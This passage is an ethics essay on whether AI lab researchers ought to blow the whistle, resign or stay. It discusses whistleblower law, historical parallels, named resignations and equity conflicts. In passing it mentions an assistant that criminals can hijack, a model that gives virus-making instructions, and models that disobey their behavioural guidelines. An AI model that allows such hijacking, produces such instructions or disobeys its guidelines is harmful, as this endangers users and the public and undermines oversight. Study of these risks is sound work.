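Suppose an AI researcher believes that her company's next model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Read literally, De George's conditions don't permit her to go public, because they cover only products that *will* do harm. But it would be odd if she could reveal a fault that was certain to kill five people but had to keep quiet about a 10% chance of killing thousands. The size of the harm and its probability should be considered together, as they are in the Hand formula. If so, she may go public once she has tried to get the problem fixed internally.

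It is harder to show that she must. Her 10% estimate is a judgment, and an impartial observer may not share it. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who has studied the same public evidence, says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic can't build superintelligent AI at all. Her estimate also isn't much of a secret, since senior employees have published theirs.

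The researcher can document something more specific, such as a test that the company promised and then dropped, or a memo that an executive overruled. Results showing that criminals can hijack a payment assistant one time in twenty would convince most people, whatever they think about the risk of extinction. So a researcher who isn't sure that AI threatens humanity can still have a duty to reveal what she knows about one release.

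A researcher will rarely know beforehand whether speaking will change anything. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, and Sayidali and colleagues write that the company backed down after press coverage. OpenAI could easily have waited for reporters to lose interest. On De George's conditions, his refusal was probably admirable but not required. A confidential report to a regulator is much less risky for her than an interview, though, so a smaller chance of success should be enough to make it a duty. She can also limit what she reveals, for example by telling a regulator that a model gives working instructions for making a virus without publishing the instructions.

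The philosopher Michael Davis objected that whistleblowers often fail to prevent any harm, so a theory based on preventing harm leaves too many of them without a duty to speak out. He based the duty on complicity instead, arguing that an employee must speak out if her own work will otherwise contribute to a serious wrong. On this view, if a company will misuse a tester's report to reassure customers, she has a duty to correct the company's claims publicly, even if she expects the launch to go ahead. I find this more convincing than De George's account for people who do the tests themselves, but less useful for an employee who learns of a danger in somebody else's project.

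De George's rule about trying every internal channel also lets a company postpone disclosure by making its complaints procedure slow. *A Right to Warn*, a June 2024 open letter by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reasonably proposes that employees should first use an adequate anonymous channel if their company has one, but should be free to go public if it doesn't.

### Which whistleblowers does the law protect?

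The same letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), states the main complaint about existing law, that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity" when many AI risks are not yet regulated. A researcher who reports that her company halved its testing may lack the legal protection she would have if she reported fraud, because halving the testing may be lawful.

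California's SB 53 partly closed this gap in January 2026. It forbids covered developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

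The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments limited who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who works on speeding up training and notices a danger by chance may not qualify. A danger below the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, such as the medical assistant that killed nine women, would not qualify either. The law also doesn't list telling a newspaper as a protected report.

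California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of the law. This may help more AI workers than it seems to, because a large developer violates SB 53 if it cuts short the testing promised in its safety framework, and any engineer can report that violation.

There is still no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report a security weakness, a breach of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, even if that failure was otherwise legal. Grassley tried to hurry the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs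 Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. A researcher should ask a lawyer which of these rules applies to her before she reports anything, and preferably before she copies any documents.

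### Leaving, quietly or loudly

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year, when it became clear that Germany wouldn't have a bomb, Rotblat asked permission to leave.

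Historians usually describe Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, he recalled why others had stayed. Many were curious to see whether their calculations were right and wanted to postpone any debate until after the test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers.

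Some who stayed objected. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, whose warnings about Germany had helped start the project, collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless the terms of surrender had been made public and Japan had refused them. Truman apparently didn't see it before the attack on Hiroshima.

Neither Rotblat nor Szilard stopped the bomb. Rotblat's departure could hardly have influenced anyone at the time, because he had agreed to tell colleagues he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland. He had far more influence later, when he worked with Bertrand Russell and others on a manifesto against nuclear war and on the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met. The conferences helped lead to the 1963 test ban. But Szilard, who stayed on the project, also campaigned for arms control after the war, so a scientist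 doesn't have to leave a project early to oppose it effectively afterwards.

Rotblat had joined for a reason that events could prove wrong, and he noticed when they did. An AI researcher who joins a company because it is more careful than its rivals could likewise write down what she would expect to see if that stopped being true, before her friendships and mortgage depend on the job.

Jacob Coxon publicly announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, whereas Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on the companies, rather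 than fake. He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, according to Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. That is a fair complaint on behalf of ordinary readers, but Coxon did ask his colleagues to consider using the moment "to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Within days, AI workers were urging their executives to pause development, though Coxon was not the only reason, since they had been worried since the attack on Hugging Face.

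Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He left because he expected that it would, since companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. The main risk of leaving because of a forecast is that if everyone who expects the company to cut corners does so, nobody who minds will be there when it happens. But Coxon's job was to make training work better, so each month he waited, he would have been helping to build the systems he feared.

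### Agreeing with the warning and staying

Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he also said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also backed Coxon. In a thread that The Code archived, he said he stayed because he hoped his research would make these outcomes less likely.

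Coxon and Hubinger can both be right, because their jobs were different. Hubinger looks for ways to detect and correct bad behaviour in models. If he left, Anthropic would probably keep building models, with somewhat worse research into their faults. His statement also partly meets the duty Wisor describes to speak openly about what is wrong with the work.

Hubinger's post lost him some credibility. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people treated it as a blunder or as fear-based marketing. A company whose own head of alignment science says this can seem admirably honest, and investors and the public may then trust it more than they should. Hubinger can reduce this risk by being as open about any specific failures he learns of as he was about the general danger.

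The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given the most detailed defence of working at such a company. In November 2025, after about seven years studying the dangers of AI for Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, he announced that he was joining Anthropic. He would help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. He also wrote that technology like Anthropic's had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future.

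His argument goes roughly like this:

- Companies at the front of the field can do some useful things that others can't, such as studying the newest models and showing the public evidence of danger. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them, and that this outweighs what it adds to the race.
- Even if Anthropic does more harm than good overall, his own work there could still do more good than harm. An employee normally strengthens whatever the company is already doing, but some jobs push the other way.
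- Slowing AI down is extremely important, but people also need to learn how to make it safe. Otherwise they would gain time and have little to show for it.
- He will learn how developers actually work, after years of writing about them from outside.

Carlsmith concedes that no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on everyone, and that no developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence. He thinks the medical and economic benefits don't justify the danger, so the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else would. He accepts that most of the danger may come from models that disobey the document he is helping to write. He is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when this would be very expensive, and says there may come a time when it should drop out of the race unilaterally.

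Readers pressed him on that last point, since a willingness to leave means little without some idea of when. One asked what conditions would make it right for Anthropic to drop out, and quoted Holden Karnofsky's answer to a similar question. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask whether a pause would persuade anyone else to stop. This is sensible but leaves a lot of room for wishful thinking, because the signs will probably be unclear for a long time.

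Another reader thought that employees who share Carlsmith's views should press Anthropic's policy staff to express them to politicians. This seems right to me, because someone whose only excuse for the work is that nobody has stopped everyone else should want the company to use its influence to stop everyone.

### Shares and judgment

Carlsmith also took shares, which are a large part of what AI companies pay. A critic objected that someone who helps to judge whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if it isn't. Suppose a safety researcher holds shares worth $5 million, and delaying a release would cut the company's value by 4%. Recommending the delay would mean recommending something that costs her $200,000.

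An Anthropic employee replied that he didn't notice the money affecting his decisions when he argued for costly precautions. Others pointed out that people often don't notice what influences them. He agreed, but thought that friends, status and a secure job influenced him far more than the share price. He may well be right, but that isn't very reassuring, because his shares could still add to those influences.

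Carlsmith acknowledged the conflict of interest and decided to accept the shares for now. He planned to give some of the money away, but said he also cared about his freedom, his family and perhaps having children. He promised to reconsider as he learned more about his role.

Promising shares to charity only partly solves the problem, because someone who cares about the charity still wants the price to rise. Paying safety reviewers in cash would be better. The company would have to pay them about as much in total as their colleagues, or it would be rewarding people for choosing to make models more powerful instead. It could also give the final decision on a release to someone with no shares.

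A researcher who owns shares in her company can be more persuasive when she asks her colleagues for a delay, since she would lose money too. Outsiders are harder to convince, because they can't easily tell whether a frightening statement hurts the company or advertises it. This is why it mattered that Coxon resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. He still had a financial interest through his OpenAI shares, but he had clearly given something up.

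| | What he believed | What he did | Main weakness of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rotblat, 1944** | Germany would not have a bomb, so his reason for building one was gone | Left quietly | Colleagues didn't know why, so they couldn't follow |
| **Carlsmith, 2025** | AI has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, but he could do good at Anthropic | Joined | He has shares, and Anthropic may not make the sacrifices he hopes for |
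| **Coxon, 2026** | Companies in a race will cut corners on a technology that could kill everyone | Left loudly | Anthropic has one worried employee fewer |
| **Hubinger, 2026** | The chance of extinction within a decade is over 10%, but Anthropic is trying its best | Stayed and said so | His presence may make the company look safer than it is |

Carlsmith, Coxon and Hubinger broadly agree about the danger, so a researcher can't use the probability of extinction alone to decide whether to leave. She also has to consider how much her own work increases or reduces the danger, and whether her company still listens to people like her.

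### Dirty hands

Philosophers say a person faces a problem of dirty hands when they have to take part in something wrong to achieve something good. In 2023 Henrik Skaug Sætra, Mark Coeckelbergh and John Danaher applied the idea to AI ethicists, who can either work with large technology companies or try to change them from outside.

An ethicist inside a company can talk directly to the people in power. But her work may make its products more attractive, and the company can use her to show how seriously it takes ethics, a practice known as ethics-washing. She may also come to see only the problems the company is willing to fix. Sætra and colleagues add that if every ethicist joined a company, the companies would become even more powerful and no independent critics would be left.

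A researcher outside the company keeps her independence and is more credible when she condemns it. But she may find that nobody with power listens to her, and that much of her research funding still comes from the same companies. Sætra and colleagues think work both inside and outside the companies is desirable, but that fundamental change has to come from outside, mainly through governments strong enough to control the companies.

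They suggest that a researcher inside a company imagine reporting an unwelcome result, first to her managers and then in public, and ask whether the company would resist, ignore her or punish her. Their example is Timnit Gebru, whom Google seemingly forced out after she helped write a paper on the dangers of large language models. If a researcher already knows she would never dare to make such a report, she has much less influence than she tells herself.

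The argument for working outside AI companies is weaker for technical safety researchers than for ethicists. An ethicist at a university can criticise a released product, but nobody can test an unreleased model without access to it. Governments could give independent evaluators that access, which would reduce researchers' need to join a company to study its most dangerous systems.

### Should people shun AI workers?

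The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks critics of AI have been far too polite. He argues that people direct moral judgments at other people more readily than at abstract forces such as competition. He also thinks the public won't believe critics who say a company is risking the lives of all our children and then go to dinner with its engineers. He compares AI with tobacco and other industries in which ordinary people were drawn into something terrible, and thinks stigma is often the best way to fight such an industry. He would call the people who build AI evil and ostracise them, but welcome back those who leave and expose what they saw.

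The comparison with tobacco works only in part. In 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. Many AI researchers, by contrast, have said publicly that their product may be deadly. That is more honest, but it also means they can't plead ignorance. Cigarettes harm people when used as intended, whereas most uses of AI are harmless or helpful. But most adult smokers chose to smoke, while nobody asked the farmer in Malawi whether to accept the risks of AI.

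Some people who share Miller's fears still object to calling individuals evil. One of them replied that critics should condemn the work, because condemning the person ends the conversation and makes it harder for her to change her mind gradually. Miller answered that a decade of friendly conversation had not slowed anything down. The exchange also produced comparisons with the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who had lost much of their extended family in the Holocaust, found the comparisons abhorrent and did not want to talk to anyone who made them.

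Stigma may also drive out the most careful researchers, since people who care most about doing right are likely to feel it most. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 20 are unusually careful. If stigma drives away 10 of the careful ones and 8 of the others, the careful share falls from 20% to about 12%. The company will also work more slowly with 18 fewer researchers, and some good graduates may never apply. Whether the public is safer depends on whether the slowdown outweighs the loss of care, and nobody has measured either.

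Critics could avoid much of this problem by judging people according to the work they do. Someone who makes models more powerful while believing that they may kill everyone needs a much better justification than a good salary, and her friends are entitled to ask her for it. Someone who tests models for dangerous faults and reports what she finds is doing what most critics want somebody to do, and blaming her equally would discourage that work.

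Shunning everyone at a company is a crude punishment because it gives nobody a hearing and treats a tester who fought for a delay the same as the executive who refused it. People who want more researchers to speak out could offer them jobs and pay their legal costs, which would make refusing or resigning much less frightening.
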